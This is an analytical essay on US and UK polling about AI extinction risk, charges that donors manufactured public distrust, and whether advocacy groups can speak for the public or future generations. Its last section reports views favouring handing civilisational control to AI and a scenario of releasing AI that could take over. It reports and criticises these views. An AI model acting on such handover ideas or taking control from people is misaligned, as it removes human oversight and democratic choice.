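Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The answers are hard to interpret, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be "very concerned" about it because it would be so terrible. In its daily question for Britons on 10 September 2026, YouGov avoided this problem by asking whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect.

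Even people who think extinction likely seldom treat AI as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted by the magazine The Argument in May and June. In the poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI. Most of the 6% who named AI must therefore have had other reasons.

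Those other reasons appear in polls. In the YouGov survey, 81% were concerned about deepfakes, 81% about privacy and 76% about AI replacing human jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that when Fox News asked voters in April 2026 what AI helps and hurts, 63% said it hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

Support for regulation in general is also weak evidence of support for a particular law. In YouGov's poll, 75% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI. YouGov then asked the same respondents whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, one of the main disputes in American AI policy. Only 40% opposed this, while 31% supported it and 30% weren't sure. An organisation that opposes such a block can't count the whole 75% as its supporters.

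### Polls from 2025 and 2026

The most quoted recent result comes from a poll for Politico by Public First, a London polling company (not the American campaign group Public First Action), which questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 17% who thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate.

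The best of the other polls come from universities, news organisations and research institutes with no obvious stake in the results. They include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a large survey in 2025.

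Advocacy groups also commission polls, including Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) and YouGov's British poll for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

| Poll | Sponsor | Who answered | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
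| Politico, September 2026 | News outlet | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | University | US adults | Require developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | News agency and research centre | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
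| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Polling company | 1,099 US citizens | More or less regulation of AI? | 75% more, 4% less |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | University | 1,330 US citizens | Has government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 2025 | Research institutes | 3,513 UK residents | Would laws make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
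| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Advocacy group | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI? | Just under two thirds in favour |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Advocacy group | 2,000 US adults | Could AI be used in dangerous ways within a few years? | 63% yes, 17% no |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Advocacy group | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of smarter-than-human AI? | 60% in favour |

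Sponsorship seems to matter little when the question is broad. Nearly three quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and YouGov found a similar share, 75%, in favour of more regulation. Sponsorship matters more when a group chooses how to describe a danger or a remedy. Demand Progress's question mentioned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and blackmail, before asking whether AI could be dangerous. An authority can still use such a poll if it reads the full wording and doesn't treat the result as what people would have said unprompted.

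Most of this polling covers the United States, which is one of the most worried countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were, and the median across the 25 countries was 34%. An organisation that claims to speak for humanity can't support that claim with American polls alone, because most people in other countries may not share its views.

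### How the choice of answers changes support for a pause

When Politico asked respondents to choose between two statements, 48% chose the one saying that AI is "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% chose the one saying that they should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Later that month, Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down.

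A gap of 18 points in polls of this kind is very unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, many people want something between a halt and full speed, which Politico's question did not offer. The words "good enough" also gave people a reason to choose a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) concluded, as Quinnipiac did, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

A group that wants a halt can honestly quote the 48%, and one that wants slower development can add Quinnipiac's 30% and 47% to get 77%. An opponent of a halt can just as honestly point out that 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents didn't choose one. An authority should therefore ask applicants for every poll they know of on a proposal, not only the one they prefer. If the matter is important, the authority could commission its own poll and give each half of the sample a different wording.

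Answers about extinction are at least as sensitive to how the question is asked. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans to rate possible causes of extinction one by one, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. That April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the single most likely cause, and only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

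### The charge that donors manufactured distrust

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said public distrust of AI was manufactured and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that his evidence was that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. If he is right, an organisation's agreement with the public may only reflect its own donors' influence on public opinion.

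Those two percentages match the results of a survey by the polling company Ipsos, published in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. They are weak evidence for the charge. The same survey put the Netherlands at 36% and Canada at 40%, so Sacks would need to explain why Dutch people are no keener on AI than Americans, even though they are not the main audience for this spending. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, while the donors were spending heavily. Ipsos also warns that its online sample in China is more urban and better educated than the population.

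Trends in public opinion are a better test. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Almost all of the increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when millions of people were first trying ChatGPT. The best-known public warnings about extinction came out in the same months, so the timing can't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings mattered more. But concern then stayed level for three years while the donors' spending grew, which suggests that the spending wasn't driving concern.

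Fear of extinction, the risk the donors focus on, hasn't grown steadily either. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November that year, YouGov found 43%. A survey in late 2024 found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. By the spring of 2026, after three more years of campaigning, the figure was back at 45%, about the same as in April 2023. The April 2023 figure isn't a clean baseline, though, because the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a pause less than two weeks earlier.

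Other polls do show attitudes getting worse, but only recently. Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Nearly four in ten now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, Semafor reports. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So when Sacks made his charge, Gallup's most recent figures had shown attitudes improving.

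Jobs are a more likely cause of the recent change. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made much the same point to Roytburg in response to Sacks. He said that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, and that these aren't the fears the billionaires talk about.

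This is a good reply to Sacks, but it weakens catastrophic-risk organisations' own claim to represent the public. If most distrust of AI comes from worries about work and privacy, most distrustful people are not asking for the programme these organisations offer. A trade union or a privacy group could claim to represent them with at least as much justification.

### Paid influencers

Some of these organisations have openly set out to change public opinion. The Washington Post described the effort in an April 2026 story, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). ControlAI pays creators to make videos. Its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute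 has funded 30 media projects on AI safety since 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans that researches how to reach the public, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

The two ControlAI videos can't have moved national opinion much by themselves. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a change of one percentage point means that 2.7 million people have changed their minds. Even if all 3.4 million views came from different American adults, about four in five of them would have had to change their minds to move opinion by one point. The wider campaign includes more than these two videos, and viewers talk to other people, but the campaign began in 2025, two years after the big rise in Pew's figures.

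The strongest evidence for Sacks here is the change in opinion among young adults, who spend a lot of time with this kind of media. Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Over the same two years, it fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Influencers could explain some of that difference, but so could the job market, and the polls can't separate the two explanations. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

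Donors pay for journalism as well. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian and pays their salaries, with money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and other funders in the field. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argues that the reporters' stories amplify the donors' concerns. Showing that the money affected coverage would require comparing these reporters' work with that of colleagues on the same beat.

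The AI industry also offers to pay influencers. Marketing agencies working for Build American AI offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a WIRED report quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. If paid videos make public opinion artificial, this applies to enthusiasm for AI as much as to fear of it.

### Opinion after the attacks of September 2026

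In September 2026 senior American officials began attacking effective altruism by name. The leaders of several AI companies had just called for slower development, and a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had drawn more than 110 million views. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump called the idea that AI would take over "a hoax", as Scribner reported.

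Forlini wrote a week later that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited Politico's 63%. That figure can't show growth, because Public First collected its answers on the same days that the officials made their remarks and there is no earlier result to compare it with. Quinnipiac gives a better comparison because it had asked the same question in March. At the end of September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. On this measure, public concern was little changed after the attacks.

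They may have had more effect on the gap between the parties. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll in October, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The three pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish whether the gap is widening.

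One comparison does use the same question over time. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity, and by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Two dates are too few to tell how much of the change followed the attacks. Even so, an organisation with this concern could have claimed in 2023 that liberals and conservatives shared it about equally, and it can no longer claim that.

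### Telling persuasion from manufacture

Paying to spread a belief doesn't make it artificial. Health charities paid for adverts saying that smoking causes cancer, and people who changed their minds because of the adverts had learned something true. A campaign manufactures opinion when it works by hiding who is speaking, saying false things, or keeping people from hearing the reply.

A pollster could test for two of these, concealment and one-sidedness. Suppose the pollster splits a random sample of 4,000 people into four equal groups. One watches nothing, one watches a campaign's video, one watches it after learning who paid for it, and one watches it together with a reply from the industry. Support for a pause is 40% in the group that saw nothing and 50% in the group that saw only the video. If support stays near 50% in the other two groups, the video persuaded people without relying on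 either. If it falls back to 40% among those who know the sponsor, the campaign depended on concealment. If it falls back among those who also saw the reply, the campaign depended on one-sidedness. An authority could ask any applicant that spends heavily on publicity to pay for a test like this, run by an independent pollster.

Accuracy has to be checked separately, because a false claim can go uncorrected despite disclosure if the reply to it is weak. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had done poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. He took the word from a detail deep in a research paper by Anthropic, so the title had some basis, but the change shows how the need for attention can push a campaign towards the most frightening version of a finding.

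On present evidence, Sacks hasn't shown that donors manufactured American distrust of AI. Donors have tried to persuade people, and may have had some success with the young. But distrust rose most before the influencer campaigns, and fear of extinction has grown less than worry about jobs.

### Whether public-interest groups side with majorities

Political scientists have compared interest groups' positions with public opinion in other fields. Flöthe and Rasmussen (2019), in *Public voices in the heavenly chorus?*, used polling on 50 specific policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and identified which side the active interest groups took on each. Public-interest groups agreed with the majority more often than business groups did. But business groups often had majority support too, so the type of group is only a rough guide to whether the public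 agrees with it.

American evidence also suggests that interest groups' positions are only weakly related to public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies from 1981 to 2002 to calculate the correlation between what the average citizen wanted and what 43 powerful interest groups wanted. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relationship and −1 perfect opposition. The correlation was 0.12 for groups with a mass membership and −0.10 for business groups. Squaring 0.12 gives about 0.014, so the average citizen's wishes account for about 1.4% of the variation in what the mass-membership groups wanted. Some of these groups, such as trade unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP, tended to want what most people wanted, while gun owners' groups tended to want the opposite.

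In Switzerland, Giger and Klüver (2016) compared legislators' votes with the results of referendums on the same questions. Legislators with ties to business and professional groups were more likely to vote against their own constituents, and those with ties to cause groups were less likely to. This somewhat supports giving cause groups a place in decisions, although the legislators, unlike the groups, had to face voters.

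None of these researchers studied catastrophic-risk organisations, and no organisation in this field has millions of dues-paying members, as Gilens and Page's mass-membership groups did. An authority might start with a slight presumption that a catastrophic-risk organisation is closer to public opinion than an AI company's trade association, but it should soon give more weight to what the organisation proposes.

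### What agreement shows

Majority support is good evidence that a proposal appeals to more than a small elite. An organisation that wants independent safety standards for AI developers can cite the 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll, and a critic who says only a few rich donors want that policy is wrong.

Agreement with majority opinion isn't evidence that the majority has chosen an organisation to speak for it. A supermarket chain that opposes a sugar tax may agree with most of its customers, but they haven't appointed it to negotiate with the finance ministry. Similarly, people who answer a poll question about AI aren't authorising an organisation to represent them if the question doesn't mention it.

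Agreement on one question also may not extend to the next. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents wanted independent standards, but only 30% wanted to stop development until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Supporters of standards would probably disagree about who should write them and how much delay to accept in a new medicine. Asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. A seat-holder that puts most of its effort into AI escaping human control would therefore agree with the majority on standards but not on what to test for first.

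Before filling the seat, an authority can ask each applicant which of its proposals it knows most people disagree with, and whether it would still press for them if appointed. An applicant may have good reasons to do so, but it should then defend those proposals on their merits, without citing public support for something else.

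## Testing the claim to speak for future people

An applicant that disagrees with most living people can still argue that it acts for people who will live later. If humanity lasts, those people will far outnumber everyone now alive, and some of today's decisions about AI will affect them. But no poll can reach them, and they can't authorise, correct or dismiss a representative. Thompson (2010) remarks in *Representing future generations* that their representatives will be gone by the time any of them could object.

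### How a policy decides who will exist

A harder problem is that present choices affect which people will exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem and discussed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large public policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After enough generations, the population will be completely different from the one another policy would have produced.

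Suppose a government powers its AI data centres with a cheap fuel that will pollute the air two centuries from now. Ada, born in 2220, has bad lungs because of it, though her life is well worth living. If the government had chosen cleaner power, Ada's ancestors would have moved to other towns and married other people, and she would never have been born. She therefore can't say that the government made her worse off, and an organisation that opposes the fuel on her behalf is arguing for a policy that would prevent her birth.

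Few people conclude that the fuel is harmless. Parfit suggested comparing the two futures without asking who is in them. If the same number of people will live either way, the worse future is the one whose inhabitants have worse lives. That seems right, but it changes what a representative does. Thompson says the representative would then represent something like the value of human flourishing, whereas political representation normally links a representative to identifiable constituents. Theories that derive justice from an agreement have the same problem, because the terms would help determine who exists to agree to them.

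### Considering future people without representing them

Some theorists conclude that nobody can represent future people, although the living can and should take them into account. Könczöl (2013) argues in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* that people who don't yet exist have no actual rights or interests, which is a serious obstacle to representing them. Könczöl thinks institutions should instead build on the concern that living people already feel for them.

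The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen asks in *Future generations in democracy* what genuine representation of future people would add to an ordinary democracy with good procedures for considering the future. He thinks its supporters overlook that it would violate political equality, could distort public deliberation and would undermine autonomy. A public-interest seat, for example, would violate political equality because it would in practice give some living people an extra voice.

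The political theorist Ludvig Beckman has also denied that the unborn have a claim to a democratic voice today. In his view, a democracy owes a say to the people its laws bind, and future people will be free to repeal ours. Thompson would answer that repeal may come too late, since a law can have irreversible effects.

If Jensen and Beckman are right, a catastrophic-risk organisation can't claim a seat as the representative of future people, but it can still give evidence about long-term effects, and officials should listen to it.

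This view gives a reason to prevent extinction, because most living people would hate to think of humanity ending. But that reason would disappear if a generation stopped caring whether anyone came after it. Its failure to have successors would wrong nobody, since the successors would never exist. Thompson objects to making our duties to the future depend on how much living people happen to care about it.

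### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson defends a limited kind of representation that he calls democratic trusteeship. He thinks democracies neglect the future partly because people prefer immediate benefits, and partly because politicians hold office briefly and answer to voters who judge laws by their present effects. He doesn't want to eliminate this neglect completely, because a democracy that attends to actual citizens is harder for idealists to push into great sacrifices for a distant goal.

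Thompson's trustees look after the democratic process, so that future citizens can decide for themselves. They don't look after everything that future people might want, because nobody knows what that will be. In the less demanding version of this duty, which Thompson adapts from John Locke's rule about taking land, each generation should leave its successors at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as it has. In the more demanding version, it should give them as much control as it can without reducing its own.

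Trusteeship of this kind largely avoids the non-identity problem, because the trustee protects a process for whoever turns out to exist. It also limits what the trustee may claim. A trustee could object to an AI system that would let one government rig every later election, and equally to permanent worldwide surveillance meant to prevent extinction, but would have no special authority on how much risk to accept for a new medicine.

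Thompson argues that people should have a voice in making the laws that bind them, but after extinction there would be nobody for the laws to bind. His principle assumes that future citizens will exist and doesn't explain why they should. One could read it more broadly as a duty to preserve democracy, which extinction would end, but that would be an odd reason for wanting people to survive.

Thompson also discusses a proposal to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future and let members of environmental groups elect them. He objects that such groups disagree among themselves, that their goals leave out many important interests of future people, and that their members would have two votes while everyone else had one. Much the same objections would apply if an authority let catastrophic-risk organisations decide who speaks for the future.

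He would prefer an independent body, loosely modelled on the tribunes who protected the common people of ancient Rome and could veto laws. A commission of experts might do, but it would lack legitimacy because future people could not hold it to account and its members would be unlike them. Future people could not hold a citizens' assembly to account either, but its members would be ordinary people, and so more plausible stand-ins for the ordinary people who will live later. An expert nonprofit has both of the commission's weaknesses and is not publicly appointed.

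### What anyone can know about future interests

Thompson thinks we can safely assume that people in 2220 won't want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease, even if they don't want national parks. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four‐Branches Model of Government*, defends official bodies for future generations against three objections: that future people don't exist, that our choices affect who they will be, and that we don't know what they will want. A body that keeps to basic needs can answer the last objection fairly well, because those needs have changed little over recorded history.

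Basic needs also give a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on a theory about humanity's potential. An AI disaster that caused extinction in 2090 would kill everyone alive then, most of them born after 2026. Nearly all of them would have wanted to go on living. A trustee can act for their sake now without knowing who they will be.

But someone who never exists has no basic needs. The appeal to basic needs therefore covers the deaths that extinction would cause but not the births it would prevent.

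### Protecting people, continuing humanity and choosing its destiny

An organisation that speaks of "the future" may be making any of three claims:

- it will protect the basic interests of people who are going to live;
- it will help to ensure that people go on existing at all;
- it will steer humanity towards a particular ideal future.

How much an organisation may ask of living people depends heavily on whether it also claims to speak for future people. Suppose a measure would lower the chance of extinction this year by one percentage point. It would save 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, in expectation, which would justify a great deal of expense. If the organisation also counts the 500 trillion possible people in Sagan's estimate, the figure rises by 5 trillion. Someone who gives a possible life the same weight as an actual one could therefore justify burdens on the living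 more than 60,000 times as heavy.

People have other reasons to want humanity to continue. Many hope that their language, religion or science will outlive them. In a later version of his theory of justice, John Rawls asked each generation to save for its successors at the rate it would want all earlier generations to have followed. A similar rule would seem to forbid any generation from being the last, since no generation would have wanted an earlier one to be the last. The rule may show that we owe something to the chain of generations. But everyone who applies it already exists, so it can't show that a possible person is wronged by not being born.

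Wanting humanity to continue also leaves open how many people there should be and how they should live. Suppose one world has 10 billion people, each with a life worth 100 units of well-being, and another has 200 billion people with only 6 units each. A total utilitarian must prefer the more crowded world, because it has 1,200 billion units in total and the other has 1,000 billion. Thompson gives this sort of result as a reason not to rely on utilitarianism to represent the future. Anyone who sought the seat in order to bring about the crowded world would be pursuing an ideal that most people probably reject, as Cremer and Kemp argue of the field's founding ideas.

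Support for protecting future people doesn't entitle anyone to choose their future for them. Nearly everyone wants children born in 2090 to have clean air and not to die in an epidemic, but many of the same people would be horrified if those children had to settle other planets or copy their minds into computers. Bostrom's definition of existential risk makes it easy to move from protecting people to choosing their future, because it also covers lost potential. An authority that already asks whether a proposal makes sense for people now alive can extend the question to everyone who will be alive. If the proposal still can't be justified without appealing to the trillions of people who might exist, or to what they might achieve, it rests on an ideal that the authority has no mandate to adopt.

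### How lawyers in the field see their duties

Bliss provides the fullest evidence on how people in the field understand these duties. He interviewed 53 people and did fieldwork inside the Legal Priorities Project, a nonprofit since renamed the Institute for Law & AI, where he sat in on meetings and read internal documents. Some participants doubted that they "represent" future generations at all. A lawyer owes a client a special duty of loyalty, and they didn't see how anyone could have that relationship with people who can't give instructions.

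Advocates with a living constituency get feedback from it, whereas those who act for future people must rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing as much good as possible. One proposal calls this "internal accountability". The proposal is honest about the situation, but because nobody outside can impose a penalty, it describes something closer to conscience than to accountability. A good conscience is valuable in a seat-holder, but an authority can't check whether someone has one.

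Some participants themselves worried that if they answered only to a distant, abstract population, they would end up serving their own interests and biases. To guard against this, they measured their work against the needs of living people. For example, someone planning a $5,000 event would recall that the same money might save a child from a preventable illness, and would feel obliged to justify the event.

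Others were less troubled. One said that following the prevailing values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", because people are bad at recognising unlikely dangers and the interests of distant generations. That is a good reason to correct the public's estimate of a risk, but not to overrule the public on what is worth giving up to reduce it, which is a matter of values. Another participant thought that acting mainly for future people was more inclusive than theories of democracy that count only people now alive. Most participants accepted that they were also accountable to the living.

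Bliss suggested calling the lawyers' approach "astronomical value accountability", after the enormous number of people who might one day live. The lawyers didn't like the label, partly because it implied strong longtermism, about which most of them were uncertain or sceptical. When he asked how they could know what future people would want, they talked about basic needs and "optionality", which means avoiding irreversible choices that would leave later generations less free. So they mostly claimed to protect people and keep humanity going, and were wary of choosing its destiny. Critics who attribute the most extreme longtermist views to everyone in the field are wrong about these lawyers.

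However, an authority shouldn't expect an application to include all these doubts. Participants corrected one another for sounding too certain, but said they often played down uncertainty when they spoke to policy-makers. One said "you need to speak a different dialect with them". A confident submission may therefore hide a lively disagreement among the staff who wrote it, and an authority would be sensible to ask what objections they raised.

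They also expected trouble with real clients, because a lawsuit chosen for its effects on the distant future might do nothing for the plaintiff, or even harm them. The Legal Priorities Project said in an internal report that it wanted to avoid the mistreatment that some plaintiffs had suffered in civil rights cases.

The participants knew that white men and people from rich countries were over-represented among them, and the project supported new programmes elsewhere. A member from Kenya led an eleven-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty, hunger and corruption, but in a survey at the end, the group rated people in the far future as the cause that deserved most concern. The idea can evidently persuade people far from Oxford, but students who have just finished a course run by an advocate aren't a fair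 sample of Kenyan opinion, and they are even less representative of future people.

Bliss's findings come from the movement's legal wing and from close observation of one organisation that gave a researcher access. Campaigners and grantmakers may worry less than the people Bliss studied about whether they represent anyone.

### A guardian with a mandate in law

An organisation that decides for itself to act for future people is a self-appointed trustee. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created an official trustee, the Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner must act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs" and encourage public bodies to take more account of the long-term effects of what they do. This mandate is close to the basic-needs view, and it doesn't authorise the commissioner to pursue a theory of humanity's ultimate purpose.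 A nonprofit's board can rewrite its mission, but the commissioner would need the Welsh parliament to change the law.

The commissioner's powers are modest. The commissioner can review how a public body is looking after the long term and make recommendations, but can't veto anything. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, and it must publish its response. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new stretch of motorway around Newport, but the decision was made by an elected politician, the first minister, who dropped the plan in 2019 because of its cost and environmental damage. A nonprofit with a seat under tripartism would have far more power than the commissioner.

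Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for a single seven-year term, which gives the commissioner one less reason to please them. They can dismiss a commissioner who is unfit, or unable or unwilling to do the job. In most nonprofits the board appoints and dismisses the director, and nobody outside can do either.

Future people did not choose the Welsh commissioner. The law makes up for their absence with a written duty and living people who can enforce it. Thompson describes such a role as a surrogate for the missing constituents, because the holder answers to the requirements of the job. That works only if someone outside the role can tell whether the holder is meeting those requirements.

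Official guardians are vulnerable because they depend on the politicians whose short-sightedness they are supposed to correct. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and appointed no successor when its head's term ended in 2006. Hungary's parliament elected a separate commissioner in 2008, but in 2012 the post became a deputy position in the general ombudsman's office. A nonprofit with its own income is harder to silence, which is an advantage in an adviser or critic. But where a statutory guardian already exists, a nonprofit applying to speak for the future would have to explain why it should do so in the guardian's place.

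### Whether the future would belong to people

Bliss notes that many of his participants were concerned about future humans, future animals, and AI systems that might one day be sentient. People can care about the welfare of such systems without wanting them to replace humans. But in 2026, a public dispute began over whether some people in the movement would let AI take humanity's place.

The main accusation came from within the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay about utilitarians in AI companies. His argument starts from the utilitarian principle that well-being counts equally whatever species enjoys it. If AI systems can feel, and can get more happiness than people from the same amount of energy, then giving them nearly all resources produces the most happiness. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman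 and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such systems get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%.

He adds that Bostrom's institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If people died out and contented AI systems spread across the galaxy, the outcome would be the worst possible disaster for humans but a good one for intelligent life. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk can be read the same way, since it doesn't mention human beings.

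Hendrycks's evidence about individuals is much weaker. He lists marriages, a shared house and movement ties among senior people at Anthropic, but these connections don't show what any of them believes. He concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but fears that some would accept a greater risk of it for the sake of a happier universe. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, these people might still be tempted to release AI systems that could take over. He also quotes an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns the industry, not the organisations that want to oversee it.

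A utilitarian can reject the conclusion without giving up utilitarianism. AI systems might feel nothing, or might mostly suffer, and a system with the wrong goals would not make anyone happy. The movement also puts a great deal of effort into preventing human extinction, which suggests that its members do not want it to happen.

Some people welcome replacement by AI, though often for different reasons. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity because they see it as the natural next step in evolution. Hendrycks calls such people accelerationists. They value intelligence and growth more than happiness, and he thinks they have less influence than the utilitarians.

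A milder idea, called handover, has more support. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes it from welcoming extinction. In a handover, people survive, perhaps very comfortably, but AI decides where civilisation goes. The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI shares their values. He writes that he would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity." Matthew Adelstein, the student who answered Sacks's charge about manufactured distrust, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective" AI systems because he thinks they are more likely than people to get important moral questions right.

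Nobody has good figures on how many people in the field hold this view. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) calls it mainstream among effective altruists and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo published that estimate three weeks after moving to San Francisco, so it is an impression and not a survey. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, says in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people don't always think it's good. In a Harvard lecture the month before, he said people in the industry share an intuition that such a future is inevitable (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). An estimate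 that counts people who expect a handover along with those who want one will exaggerate the support.

The dispute extended to Anthropic in November, when Mills reported that some of its employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

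*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by the report. Williams thinks the inference from Amodei's writing was reasonable and doesn't believe the denial. Amodei's distinction is sound, since a passenger in a driverless car can still vote, but it becomes harder to apply when the task is allocating a hospital's budget or supervising other AI systems.

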